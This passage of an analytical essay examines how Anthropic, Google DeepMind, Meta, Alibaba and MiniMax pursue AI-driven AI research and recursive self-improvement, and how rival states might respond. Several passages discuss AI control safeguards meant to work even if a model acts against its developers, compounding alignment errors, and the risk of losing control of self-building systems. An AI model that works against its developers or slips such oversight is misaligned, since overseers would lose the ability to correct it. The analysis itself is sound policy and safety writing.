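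Anthropic calls a neck-and-neck race destabilizing, because companies would rush out models without proper safety tests and governments would hesitate to regulate them. MAIM suggests that a wide gap is destabilizing, because the country behind has more to fear. Both could be true, since a long lead gives the leader time to be careful, if it chooses to use the time that way, but also gives the follower a stronger motive for sabotage. In its paper, Anthropic discusses the first effect at length but says little about the second, beyond claiming that an overwhelming American advantage would deter aggression.

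Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, had raised a more basic objection in October 2024. *The Hopium Wars* argued that if the West pursued the entente strategy, China would almost certainly race too, and both would cut corners on safety. Tegmark called this a suicide race, because both sides lose if either builds an AI that nobody can control. He proposed that each country instead develop controllable "tool AI" under national safety standards, and hold back anything more general until its developers could show that it was safe. A commenter attributed the disagreement to different views of how large the risk of losing control is compared with the risk of permanent authoritarian rule. Amodei takes both risks seriously, but is more optimistic than Tegmark that developers can keep control while moving fast.

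Amodei's most recent version of the strategy is more open to outsiders. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposed a coalition that would start with democracies, admit other countries that met its standards, and ideally grow to include the whole world. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression, and they would share chips with one another and deny them to adversaries. Amodei compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. The coalition would still have a military purpose, with members cooperating on AI-powered drones, cyberdefence and intelligence.

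### How much of the work Claude does

The case for a durable lead depends on AI speeding up AI research. In June 2026, Anthropic published figures on this speedup in *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the Anthropic Institute, the company's arm for studying AI's effects on society. The data run to May 2026, so newer models may already have made them outdated.

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures lines of code and not their quality.

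Staff estimates are lower but still large. In March Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent thought they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model, as without any AI. Anthropic suspects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers tend to overestimate such gains. Even a true fourfold gain would speed up research by only about 45% if returns diminish as the tenfold speedup in *Superintelligence Strategy* implies.

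Claude has also become better at loosely specified problems. On the most open-ended coding tasks, its success rate, as judged by another copy of Claude, reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the system with little explanation. Claude tested one setting after another and found the cause in about two hours, which would normally have taken a person two or three days.

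Anthropic's staff now have trouble reading code as fast as Claude writes it, so an automated Claude reviewer checks each proposed change. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website and missed the rest. Claude is also checking code that Claude wrote. OpenAI would have to let its own models check their work in the same way if its agents' output kept growing.

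Anthropic's standard experiment for new models measures how well they pursue a research goal set by someone else. Anthropic gives each model code that trains a small language model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025. Clark's newsletter, *Import AI*, gives the later results as 16.5 times in November, 30 times in February 2026 and 52 times in April, the last with Mythos Preview. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

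Much of that increase depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic cautions against expecting a similar speedup when training real models. The comparison across models is more reliable because they all started with the same code. It shows very rapid progress at a task with a fixed goal and success that can be measured by time.

Agents had more freedom in a safety project from April 2026. Anthropic asked them whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one, a small-scale version of the problem people will face with AI smarter than themselves. The researchers measured the gap between the weak supervisor's performance on its own and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two people working for about a week closed 23% of this gap, while a team of Claude agents closed 97% by proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing their findings.

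The agents worked for 800 cumulative hours and used about $18,000 of computing power, or $22.50 an hour, a rate few human researchers would accept. Two people each working an ordinary week would have put in about 80 hours, roughly a tenth as much. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, which is a large part of the work in a field where researchers often disagree about what would count as a solution. But the agents designed every experiment themselves, so the project is better evidence of autonomy than the share of code that Claude writes.

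The figures on research taste need the most careful reading. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a person chose a direction that turned out to be a detour. For each one, it showed Claude the session up to that point and asked what to do next. A second Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the suggestion with the person's choice. This second Claude preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

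Because Anthropic had picked moments when people had gone wrong, even a model with worse judgement than the researchers could have won many of these comparisons. On another 127 moments, where the person's move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If every decision belonged to one of these two groups, the researchers would have to go wrong about two-thirds of the time for Mythos Preview to match them overall. The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, since both models faced the same moments. Together, these results suggest that Claude's judgement was improving quickly but still worse than the researchers'.

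### Forecasts and goals

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, made the best-known forecast of when AI research will no longer need people. He put the chance of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* gives his estimate for 2027 as 30%. He did not expect it in 2026, but thought a model might train its successor from start to finish within a year or two, at least for models well short of the frontier.

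Clark relied mainly on public evidence rather than Anthropic's internal data. One of his examples was PostTrainBench, a test in which AI agents train a small model further to improve its scores. By April 2026 the best agents scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for versions trained by professional researchers. Clark also argued that AI would not need brilliant ideas to automate its own development, because most progress comes from making a system larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. He thinks AI is already good at much of that work.

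Clark's estimate is a forecast for the whole field, whereas OpenAI's March 2028 date is a target. The forecast could come true at OpenAI, or in China, without Anthropic doing anything. It is also a forecast about ability, since Clark defines the event as the arrival of a system that could plausibly build its own successor. He told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that a person would be able to ask such a system to make a better version of itself, but a company could have the system and decide not to ask. MAIM's line is the activity itself, so Clark's event could happen without anyone crossing it.

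Anthropic's official view is more cautious than Clark's or Amodei's. Anthropic wrote in June that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable, though it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. It described three possible futures. In the first, which it thinks unlikely, progress stalls, perhaps because research taste doesn't improve with more computing power or because chips and electricity run short. In the second, which it considers most likely on current evidence, AI does most of the development while people set the direction and judge the results. In the third, AI systems build their own successors, and people mainly oversee and verify the work.

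The second future is assisted research, but it might still alarm a rival. Anthropic describes direction-setting as a single-digit percentage of the work. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the part of a process that cannot be sped up limits the speed of the whole. If people kept 9% of the work and AI did the rest instantly, research would go about 11 times as fast. That is an upper limit, since even automated experiments take time and chips. But it is slightly more than the tenfold speedup that Hendrycks and colleagues use to illustrate the danger of a recursion, even though people would still be making the decisions.

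Anthropic is least certain about how the third future would turn out. The models might solve alignment problems that people could not, or their occasional faults might compound as each generation built the next. Clark illustrates the second possibility with an alignment method that is 99.9% accurate. If the errors compound, accuracy falls to about 95% after 50 generations and to about 61% after 500. Real errors may not accumulate so steadily, and each generation might correct some of the previous one's. Still, a country would gain little from a lead in RSI if it lost control of the models.

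It is harder to establish whether RSI is Anthropic's goal than whether it is OpenAI's. OpenAI's chief scientist says plainly that the company directs its research towards RSI. When Clark argued that automating AI research was the industry's stated aim, his evidence about his own company was its work on automated alignment researchers. Anthropic's published statements mostly treat RSI as something that may happen and that the world should prepare for. Yet the company keeps delegating more of its research to Claude, and it wants a democracy to reach RSI first. A foreign analyst would probably give little weight to the fact that Anthropic has set no date.

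### When Anthropic would slow down

In January 2026 Amodei called stopping or substantially slowing AI fundamentally untenable, because authoritarian countries would carry on and nobody could make them stop. Five months later Anthropic was more open to the idea, writing that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. It expects it would slow or pause its own work if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and all of them could verify this.

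Anthropic's essay sets demanding conditions for a global pause and stops short of urging one, although Fortune's headline said it did. Several well-resourced companies in more than one country would have to agree to stop on the same terms, with rules for what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic acknowledges that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and that a company that cheated could take the lead. Anthropic could pause alone immediately, but it argues that this would only change which company led.

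Anthropic originally promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to train any model until it could be sure that its safeguards were good enough. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, according to a Time magazine report that *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) summarizes. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that stopping alone while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone". The new policy commits Anthropic to transparency and to matching its rivals' safety efforts.

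Kaplan's argument is reasonable if Anthropic is more careful than the companies that would overtake it. But every company in the race can make the same argument, and if all of them do, none will stop first. Anthropic's old commitment to stop training depended on what it knew about its own safeguards, while the pause it now envisages depends on what its competitors do, including some in China.

This fits awkwardly with the policy of a long lead. Anthropic argues that China will engage most productively on safety when the United States is well ahead. But China might be less willing to agree to a pause when it is 12 to 24 months behind, because the pause would preserve the gap and the United States could resume from a stronger position. China would have more reason to accept a pause if the two countries were nearly level, which is the situation Anthropic wants to avoid.

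Nolan pointed out that Anthropic was advocating a pause only four months after it dropped its own commitment to hold back training, and that critics had already accused it of using talk of safety to compete. Anthropic described the February change as a pragmatic response to new political and competitive conditions. Its position is still somewhat inconsistent, because its own work makes the third future, in which it says people might lose control, more likely to arrive soon.

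Amodei wants the government to be able to restrain AI companies, including his own. In June he proposed that outside assessors test the most powerful models for four kinds of risk, one of which is automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model's deployment if the risk was unacceptable. Blocking deployment would help with products, but a company could use an unreleased model to build its successor, so the rule might come too late for recursive self-improvement.

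Axios reported in May that the Anthropic Institute's research agenda includes the question of how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, involving laboratory leaders, boards and governments. The agenda also suggests that rival countries may need something like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. *Superintelligence Strategy* also argues that rivals should understand one another's likely responses before a crisis begins, though it assumes that those responses will include sabotage.

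### Whether a lasting lead is a bid for dominance

Anthropic, like OpenAI, currently does assisted research. The safety project shows that Anthropic's agents can run a bounded investigation with very little help, but people chose the question, and the agents produced a training method, not a new generation of Claude. The third future would probably cross MAIM's line, unless the people overseeing the AI systems still understood the work well enough to redirect it.

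Anthropic's aim comes closest to the one the theory describes. Amodei expects "powerful AI" that would be smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. This is close to what Hendrycks and colleagues mean by superintelligence. He wants democracies to reach it first, use it to gain military superiority, and contain autocracies. OpenAI's goal of remaining at the frontier of AI research is more modest.

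This differs from a bid for unilateral dominance. The lead would belong to a coalition whose members would keep their sovereignty and share the benefits, and Amodei's stated purpose is to prevent conquest and repression. Anthropic also rejects the idea of a race with a finish line after which one side has won for good. But China could join only by accepting standards that its present government would find very hard to meet. If it stayed out, it would face a coalition with far stronger weapons, and Amodei's good intentions would be unlikely to reassure it.

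The strategy needs a state, because a company cannot ban chip exports or command a military alliance. Amodei wrote in 2024 that his plan would require close cooperation between AI companies and democratic governments. Anthropic already considers it important to supply AI to American and allied defence and intelligence agencies. But Amodei wants limits on what those governments may do with it, and he lists AI companies among the actors that might misuse AI to seize power. His essays are recommendations to Washington and don't prove that it has adopted his aim.

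A rival would find grounds in Anthropic's publications for both of the fears behind MAIM. Amodei describes how a leader in AI might overcome nuclear deterrence, and the company's June essay describes how people might lose control of AI that builds itself. A sceptical government could discount some of this as advertising. Nolan reports that some observers suspected the June essay was meant to stir up excitement, because it came out a week after Anthropic confidentially filed for a stock market listing. The export controls would be harder to discount. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, as Amodei recommends, and Chinese officials could reasonably treat each new restriction as a step towards the lead he describes, whatever Washington's reasons were.

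## Google DeepMind and Meta: self-improving systems and stated aims

Google DeepMind, which makes Google's Gemini models, has set no public date for automating AI research, and its leaders talk about self-improvement more as a means than as a goal. But it has used AI to speed up its own AI development since at least 2025, and it now credits self-improvement for much of its recent progress. By contrast, the chief executive of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in July 2025 that superintelligence was in sight, but gave little evidence that Meta's systems were improving themselves.

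### What Google DeepMind's leaders want

Google DeepMind's website describes its mission as solving intelligence to advance science and benefit humanity, which is much broader than automating research. Demis Hassabis co-founded the laboratory and ran it until August 2026. In May of that year, Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) quoted him as saying that all the leading laboratories were "quite focused" on recursive self-improvement, which would speed up research but also carried risks. He had so far seen only "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents make engineers much more productive. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) around 2030 and thought 2029 was possible, but he gave no date for automated research.

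The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for* reports that Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, said recursive self-improvement was becoming a key part of the case for spending on AI, and that current AI revenues could not support that spending. Google's parent company, Alphabet, expects capital spending of up to $205 billion in 2026. Sekhon was describing the whole industry, and a strategy chief has an interest in making the payoff sound close. But if investors are paying partly for self-improvement, Google has a strong financial reason to pursue it, whether or not it announces a deadline.

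Koray Kavukcuoglu, who succeeded Hassabis, told the Financial Times in November 2026 that leading in AI was the company's highest priority and that the goal of reaching AGI first always guided it, according to the Arabic version of the interview, Morris's *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها* (2026). He attributed the recent jump in Gemini's abilities and its faster releases to self-improvement. He also said that Google would never give up human oversight entirely, because it might lose control of a superintelligence.

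Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, left with three other prominent Google researchers to found Discovery Loop, which has a more definite plan. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses both its CEO and chief scientist*, the company will start by automating large machine-learning experiments, from the hypothesis to the analysis of results, and later extend the approach to other sciences. Alphabet is investing in the company, will supply cloud computing, and plans to develop a research framework with it. Alphabet therefore has a stake in a declared plan to automate AI research, although Google DeepMind itself has published no comparable plan.

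### How AlphaEvolve improves programs

The best-documented example of Google using AI to improve its own AI is AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that searches for better algorithms. Gemini models propose changes to a program, and automatic tests check them (Google DeepMind, 2025).

A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes a test that can score any version. The test might confirm that the program's answers are correct and then measure how fast it runs. AlphaEvolve selects some of the better versions so far and shows them to Gemini with their scores. Gemini proposes edits, and AlphaEvolve runs and scores each new version. It stores the promising ones in a database and uses them as examples in the next round. The database also preserves some variety, because a search that always copied the highest-scoring version could get stuck on a mediocre design.

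Many of AlphaEvolve's proposals fail, but this matters little when a computer can reject a bad program in seconds or minutes. The method works less well when nobody can write a quick, reliable test. Checking whether a program gives the same answers in less time is easy, but checking whether a new training method will still work in a model a hundred times larger is much harder because it may require an expensive training run. AlphaEvolve can therefore automate a good deal of engineering without the research taste to decide which problems matter.

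In Google's first reported results, AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in the company's datacenters, which recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. It also found a way to divide up large matrix multiplications, which make up most of the computation in a neural network. This made one piece of Gemini's training software 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

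Those two figures imply that the software had accounted for only about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about that much. If every later discovery also saved 1%, Google would need about 70 of them to halve the training time. Gemini powers AlphaEvolve, which speeds up Gemini's training, but each round of this loop contributed very little in 2025.

By May 2026 AlphaEvolve had become part of Google's regular infrastructure. According to FeedBagel's *AlphaEvolve*, a summary of the company's update, the system took two days to find efficient rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, a task that had taken people months. It also proposed an unusual circuit that Google built into its next generation of TPUs, the chips it designs for AI. This creates a second feedback loop, through hardware, but it is slow because a better circuit helps train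 new models only after Google has had the chips made and installed.

Other companies now use AlphaEvolve too. According to daily.dev, the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its models, and the software company Schrödinger used it to quadruple the training speed of its models of molecular forces. Google made the agent generally available to its cloud customers in July 2026, according to Nawalgaria's product announcement. Customers can therefore automate part of their AI research without aiming to build superintelligence, which is a good reason for MAIM to exempt assisted research.

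### Agents with a computing budget

Google DeepMind's newer research agents have more freedom. Kavukcuoglu said on the lab's own podcast in November 2026 that agents control part of its computing power and use it to run experiments for the next Gemini model. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* that the agents decide which experiments to run, manage the budget and carry out the work. Schock (2026) writes in *Deepmind* that they also evaluate the results.

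Letting agents choose experiments is a more important step towards autonomy than having them write code, because choosing experiments is part of setting the direction of research. With AlphaEvolve, a person defines the problem and writes the test, whereas an agent with its own budget can drop one line of inquiry and move that budget to another. How much this matters depends on how much computing power the agents control, which Google DeepMind has not disclosed. If they have 1% of it, they may be exploring minor ideas that people have no time for, but with half of it they would be making many of the decisions that shape the next model. It would also matter whether they could change Gemini's design or only tune its settings.

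Kavukcuoglu said on the podcast that full recursive self-improvement was still some way off. Within days, the Financial Times published an interview in which he credited self-improvement for the laboratory's recent success. The two statements are compatible if he used the term in different senses, as OpenAI's staff have. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) describes the present version as AI that helps researchers design models, adjust their settings, generate training data and fix faults. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that this process could run without people.

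It is also hard to tell how much of the recent progress came from AI assistance. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November 2026, much faster than its earlier pace. But the four are variants of one family that balance speed and depth differently, so they don't represent four generations of research. Kavukcuoglu gave another explanation in the same interview, telling Morris that the laboratory had not become good overnight and that investments it chose six or seven months earlier had gradually produced results. Google has not published agent success rates like OpenAI's or staff estimates like those Anthropic collected, which would help outsiders separate these causes.

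### Google's thresholds for automated research

Google's Frontier Safety Framework does, however, set "critical capability levels" for its models' ability to do machine-learning research. Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro defines these as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. The framework also sets them for cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

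The September 2025 version of the framework has two levels for research. A model reaches the acceleration level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate. It reaches the automation level when it could do all the work of any Google team working to improve AI, at roughly the same total cost. The automation level is closer to an intelligence recursion but, like the event in Clark's forecast, it describes what a model could do, whether or not anyone uses it that way.

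Reaching either level would call for better protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which a thief would need to copy. The framework uses RAND's five-level scale for the security of weights. It recommends level 3 for acceleration, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. For automation it recommends level 4, which should stop most ordinary operations by the world's most capable hackers, including those working for states. Only level 5 is meant to withstand the most capable states when they make a target their top priority. A rival that believed Google was about to gain a decisive advantage would probably give it that priority, so level 4 security might not prevent the theft or sabotage that MAIM predicts.

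The framework also calls for a safety case, a structured argument that the company has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. For the research thresholds, Google extended this requirement to large-scale use inside the company. The requirement therefore covers unreleased models, which Amodei's proposed power to block deployment would not cover. But Google would review its own safety case, and no outside body could use the framework to stop the work.

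Google's tests found that neither Gemini 2.5 Pro nor Gemini 3 Pro had reached a critical level in any area. Both models predate Gemini 4 and Kavukcuoglu's remarks about self-improvement. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists monitoring and prevention under AI control, which means safeguards intended to limit the damage even if a model is working against its developers. These safeguards become more important when agents choose and run experiments themselves.

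The acceleration level is awkward to apply because it depends on the cause of faster progress as well as its speed. If self-improvement produced the recent leap, as Kavukcuoglu says, Google has to consider whether it has already reached that level. To decide, it would have to estimate how quickly Gemini would have improved with the same chips and researchers but no AI assistance. METR faced the same problem when it tried to explain OpenAI's faster progress in pretraining.

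Testing one model at a time might also miss what many agents can do together. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026), an essay for the DeepMind Institute, suggests that AGI may arrive through societies of agents whose combined abilities exceed those of any single model. If so, a large group of agents might be able to replace a research team even if no single model could.

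### Meta's announcement of superintelligence

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published his letter *Personal Superintelligence* on 30 July 2025. He wrote that over the previous few months Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", and that the improvement was slow but undeniable. He concluded that superintelligence was in sight and expected the rest of the decade to determine what kind of technology it would become.

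The letter gave no measurements. On a call with investors the same day, Zuckerberg gave the example of a team that had used Meta's Llama 4 model to build agents that could improve Facebook's algorithm, but he said this was happening only on a small scale. A better Facebook algorithm does not make the next version of Llama more intelligent, so the example is weaker evidence of recursive self-improvement than AlphaEvolve's 1% saving, which at least made it cheaper to train the model that AlphaEvolve runs on.

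Zuckerberg wanted to give everyone a personal superintelligence that would help them pursue their own goals. He contrasted this with companies that, in his view, wanted to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work. Much of what he described, such as helping people to create things and be better friends, would not require superintelligence as Hendrycks and colleagues define it, so he may have used the word to mean a very good assistant. But he also wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly, which suggests he expected something more powerful.

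By then Meta had hired Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with two others. The paper warned that bids for superintelligence would provoke sabotage. In June 2025, three months after it came out, Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, and Wang left Scale to join Meta. Zuckerberg made him chief AI officer and put him in charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

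This is less contradictory than it looks. Wang's paper was mainly about states, and it accepted that companies would compete to sell AI. A foreign intelligence service might still give his public record more weight than that distinction. In January 2025 he took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win the AI war. An official in Beijing who read the advertisement, the paper and Zuckerberg's letter could reasonably wonder whether Meta's project was purely commercial.

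Meta was slower than Google to treat automated research as a danger in itself. Its first Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but set no threshold for AI that does AI research. In July 2025, Zuckerberg presented self-improvement as a sign of progress.

### How the two companies fare on the four tests

Neither company's known work is an intelligence recursion. Google comes closer because its agents choose some experiments and control some resources, whereas Meta's example involved improvements to an existing product. Kavukcuoglu's promise about oversight is as open-ended as OpenAI's talk of supervision. Google could keep that promise by having a person approve each final training run while agents made every earlier decision.

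Meta states its aim more provocatively than Google does. Zuckerberg announced the aim that Hendrycks and Schmidt had singled out in TIME, but he proposed distributing the technology widely and did not suggest using it to subdue other countries. Google wants to reach AGI first, but the advantages it usually describes are scientific and commercial. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) presented the model as a tool for coding, office work and cyberdefence. Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’* quotes Hassabis on the hope of curing hundreds of diseases.

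In February 2025, when Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons, Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, also argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. Their position is milder than Amodei's plan for military superiority, but it makes Google's wish to be first harder to explain as ordinary competition between companies.

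Both companies work with the American government, but neither is part of a state project to build superintelligence. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI contracts for AI worth up to $200 million each. Meta opened its Llama models to American defence and security agencies in November 2024. Even at its full value, Google's contract is about a thousandth of what Alphabet expects to invest in 2026, so the government is a customer rather than the funder of Google's AI development.

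A rival would worry more about Meta if it judged the two companies by their announcements, but judging them by their activities seems sounder, and that would make Google the greater worry. Google has its own chips and datacenters, a leading model, and agents already working on the next one. It discloses little about how much those agents do, so a nervous government would have to guess. The government would have some reason to estimate that the agents do a lot, because employees of both companies joined the July 2026 appeal for Washington to help pace automated AI development.

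## Chinese companies: Alibaba's roadmap and MiniMax's self-evolving model

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing group that makes the Qwen models, has said it aims to reach superintelligence through recursive self-improvement. MiniMax, a much smaller Chinese company, announced in March 2026 that its M2.7 model had helped develop itself. Chinese laboratories generally have much less computing power than the leading American ones, and they often publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Both facts affect whether a Chinese company could gain the kind of lasting lead that MAIM is meant to deter.

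### Eddie Wu's three stages

Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming), Alibaba's chief executive, set out the company's roadmap on 24 September 2025 at the Apsara Conference, its annual cloud computing event in Hangzhou. In the English transcript in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*, he said that AGI now looked inevitable but would be only a beginning. He said AI would then develop into artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would surpass human intelligence and keep improving itself.

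Wu divided the path into three stages. In the first, models learn to reason from text people have put on the internet. In the second, which he thought AI had reached, they use tools and write code to pursue goals people set. In the third, "self-iteration", they surpass people. He gave no date for the third stage.

The first of the two parts of self-iteration was learning from the raw data of the physical world. Wu argued that outside fields such as mathematics and coding, models mostly learn from information that people have already summarized. As an example, he said a carmaker could give an AI customer surveys, which record what people say about cars, but an AI with access to all the data from the vehicles themselves might design a far better car for next year than a human team could.

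This is quite different from automating AI research. A model could learn from data from a million cars without running an experiment on its own design, and an agent could invent a better training method using only text and code.

The second part, which Wu called self-learning, includes automated AI research. He expected models to build their own training infrastructure, improve their data pipelines and upgrade their architectures. He also expected them to keep learning while in use, so that "every interaction will act as fine-tuning". Wu's third stage could include both an intelligence recursion and gradual change in a single system, which is not a recursion.

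Wu predicted that technological progress would speed up beyond imagination after this point and was optimistic about people living alongside superintelligence. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, he described no circumstances in which his company would slow down.

Alibaba had already committed money to the plan in February 2025, when it announced that it would invest 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, in AI infrastructure over three years, according to KrASIA's *Alibaba Cloud lays out vision for artificial superintelligence at Apsara Conference 2025* (2025). Wu promised further investment. But Alphabet expects to invest up to $205 billion in 2026 alone, nearly four times Alibaba's three-year commitment.

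Few Chinese executives talked this way in 2025. In *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou*, the blogger afraw called Wu China's first ASI evangelist. Afraw also described an "AGI faith gap" among the country's technologists, who constantly used the term AGI without believing in it.

### Thirty-three cycles in a month

By the next Apsara Conference, in September 2026, Wu was talking more about sales. Beijing Business Today's *云栖搭台 阿里AI等爆款* (2026) contrasts his earlier forecast of self-iterating superintelligence with his new claim that intelligence is becoming a commodity. But Alibaba's technical plan had become more specific. Li (2026) reports in *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事* that Wu called RSI the path to superintelligence and described a cycle in which a model discovers its weaknesses from real feedback, designs experiments, builds training data and evaluates the results.

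Alibaba's main evidence was an experiment with Qwen3.8-Max, its flagship model. For more than a month, the model set up training processes, created data, ran experiments and diagnosed faults. It completed 33 cycles, about one a day, and Li writes that no people were involved. The updated model scored 45 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, up from 40.

Alibaba did not say how much of this five-point gain came from self-improvement. LiveNews.co.nz's *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (2026), a copy of the press release, credits both autonomous training optimization and post-training techniques, which developers use to refine a model after pretraining. The count of 33 cycles may leave out failures, because Li describes the cycles as "effective".

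Even so, this is one of the strongest claims of autonomy any company has made, because the model was working on its own training. Anthropic's safety agents also designed their own experiments, but they were studying how a weak model could supervise a stronger one. People at Alibaba still had to start the run, provide the chips and decide what to do with the result. One cycle a day suggests each experiment was small compared with training a frontier model from scratch.

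Researcher Zhao Zhimin's survey *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (Huxiu, 2026) proposes a stricter test for recursive self-improvement (RSI), which is whether the improved system is also better at making the next improvement. Many systems can now improve themselves repeatedly within limits that people set, but Zhao finds no public evidence that any has passed this test. One system, AIDE², produced seven successively better versions of itself in eight days without supervision, and the gains carried over to unfamiliar tasks. But its developers did not show that the later versions were better at improving a system than the earlier ones.

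Alibaba could run Zhao's test by giving the old and new versions of Qwen3.8-Max the same model to improve and the same number of chips. If the new version improved that model more, the process would be producing models that are better at improving models. A five-point gain on a general index isn't enough to show this, because a model may get better at office work or mathematics without getting better at AI research.

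Alibaba also tested the model on the hardware and software that run its AI. Hu's *云栖大会观察：阿里怎么打下一阶段模型战?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Qwen3.8-Max received only the specification for a module that moves data around a chip. It worked for more than 60 hours and reduced the module's area by 42% and its estimated power use by 59.5%. In another experiment, it spent 56 hours adapting the software that runs AI models to a new processor from T-Head, Alibaba's chip design company. Throughput rose by 96%, so about half as many processors could do the same work.

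Hu concludes that a model able to build its successor by itself is still some way off. Alibaba is now training Qwen 4 and plans for later versions to have 5 to 10 trillion parameters, compared with 2.4 trillion for Qwen3.8-Max. Li quotes Alibaba as saying it wants these larger models to handle longer, more complex tasks and move "towards ASI".

### What MiniMax's model changed

MiniMax calls M2.7 its first model to participate deeply in its own evolution. M2.7 did this largely by improving the harness, or scaffold, which is the software that turns a model into an agent. A harness gives the model instructions, tools and a memory of earlier work, and determines what happens when an attempt fails.

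MiniMax had an internal version of M2.7 build a harness for its researchers. A member of the reinforcement learning team discusses an idea with the agent, which reviews earlier work, prepares the data and launches the experiment. It then monitors the results and fixes faults, while people make the critical decisions. MiniMax estimates that M2.7 can do 30% to 50% of this workflow. If the model did its share instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the team would work between 1.4 and 2 times as fast.

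In a separate experiment, MiniMax had M2.7 work alone to improve a model's programming performance by changing an internal scaffold. In each round, M2.7 examined failed attempts, planned a change, edited the scaffold's code and ran the tests again. It compared the results and either kept the change or reversed it. After more than 100 rounds, performance on MiniMax's internal tests had risen by 30%.

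M2.7 found better settings for how randomly the model chooses its words and how strongly it avoids repetition. It also wrote more specific working guidelines and added a check for agents that get stuck in a loop. These changes improved the model's performance without altering its weights.

Training a successor would mean producing new weights, which takes far more data and computing power than changing the scaffold but can give a model new abilities. Changing the scaffold is cheaper and faster, but mostly helps a model use its existing abilities better. The reported gain may be somewhat inflated, because a system that keeps whichever changes raise its score will, after 100 rounds, have kept some that fit quirks of the tests and do little for new tasks. MiniMax does not say whether it checked the result on tests that M2.7 had not used.

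Better scaffolds can still contribute to better models. MiniMax says its research harness drives the cycle that produces the next generation of models, "under the guidance set by researchers", which makes this assisted research. The Decoder compared it with OpenAI's use of GPT-5.3-Codex.

MiniMax writes, "We believe that future AI self-evolution will gradually transition towards full autonomy." It lists data construction, model training and evaluation among the stages that would need no human involvement. That would be an intelligence recursion, but MiniMax gives no date for it.

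As an early test of the idea, MiniMax entered M2.7 in 22 machine-learning competitions, each small enough to run on a single graphics processor. The model had 24 hours to improve its entries and wrote itself notes and criticisms after every round. Over three trials it won medals in an average of 66.6% of the competitions, the same as Gemini 3.1 but behind GPT-5.4 at 71.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 75.7%. The competitions have fixed goals and clear scores, so they require little of the judgement that people still provide in MiniMax's laboratory.

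### DeepSeek and other laboratories

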